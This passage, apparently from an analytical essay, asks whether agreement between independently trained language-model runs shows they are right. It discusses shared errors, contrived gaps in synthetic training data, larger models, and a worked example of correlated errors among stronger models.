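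*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a higher proportion in a much smaller sample. Four models from two companies all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer. Some of the questions may be flawed, and in at least one comparison between the companies' models, the number of matching errors was not clearly above chance. The two studies used different questions and models, so they don't establish a general rate of shared error, and they are even weaker evidence about the rate for runs that differ only by seed.

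### Contrived gaps and larger models

One objection to the evidence from synthetic tasks is that the experimenters contrived the gaps in the training data. Ordinary data might include at least a few examples that distinguish the rules, in which case the runs might agree on the right one.

The same objection applies to Stegenga and Menon's examples, in which two pieces of evidence each support a hypothesis but together count against it. They admit that the examples are contrived and say they are meant to show what is possible. They do not claim that such cases are common. This reply also works for synthetic tasks if the question is whether agreement between runs guarantees that they learned the true rule. A single set-up in which every run learns the same false rule shows that it does not, however artificial the set-up is.

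Synthetic tasks can't show how often agreement misleads people in practice, or supply the probabilities for the worked example, because the experimenter decides how large a gap to make. Language models and the BERT runs were trained on natural data and also share errors, so the problem isn't confined to artificial gaps. But those errors can have other causes, including wrong labels and difficult questions.

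A second objection is that disagreement between seeds may disappear in larger models. Zhao and colleagues found that larger networks were generally more likely to add long numbers correctly, but not always more likely to count correctly. If every sufficiently large network learned the true rule, agreement between large networks would be reliable evidence that they had learned it.

Greater agreement among larger networks doesn't show that they learned the true rule, because agreement would rise just as much if they all came to prefer the same false rule. Zhao and colleagues could tell that the additional agreement on addition was on correct answers only because they knew the sums.

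Some evidence suggests that more capable models make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* cites a separate 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that found errors became more similar as capability increased.

Better models can give the same wrong answer more often when both are wrong, as in these results, and still make fewer shared mistakes in total. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 150 of 1,000 questions and give the same wrong answer on 75 of them (50%), while two stronger models are both wrong on only 50 and give the same wrong answer on 40 (80%). A user of the stronger models would meet fewer mistakes overall, but comparing the two models' answers would reveal only 20% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 50% for the weak models.
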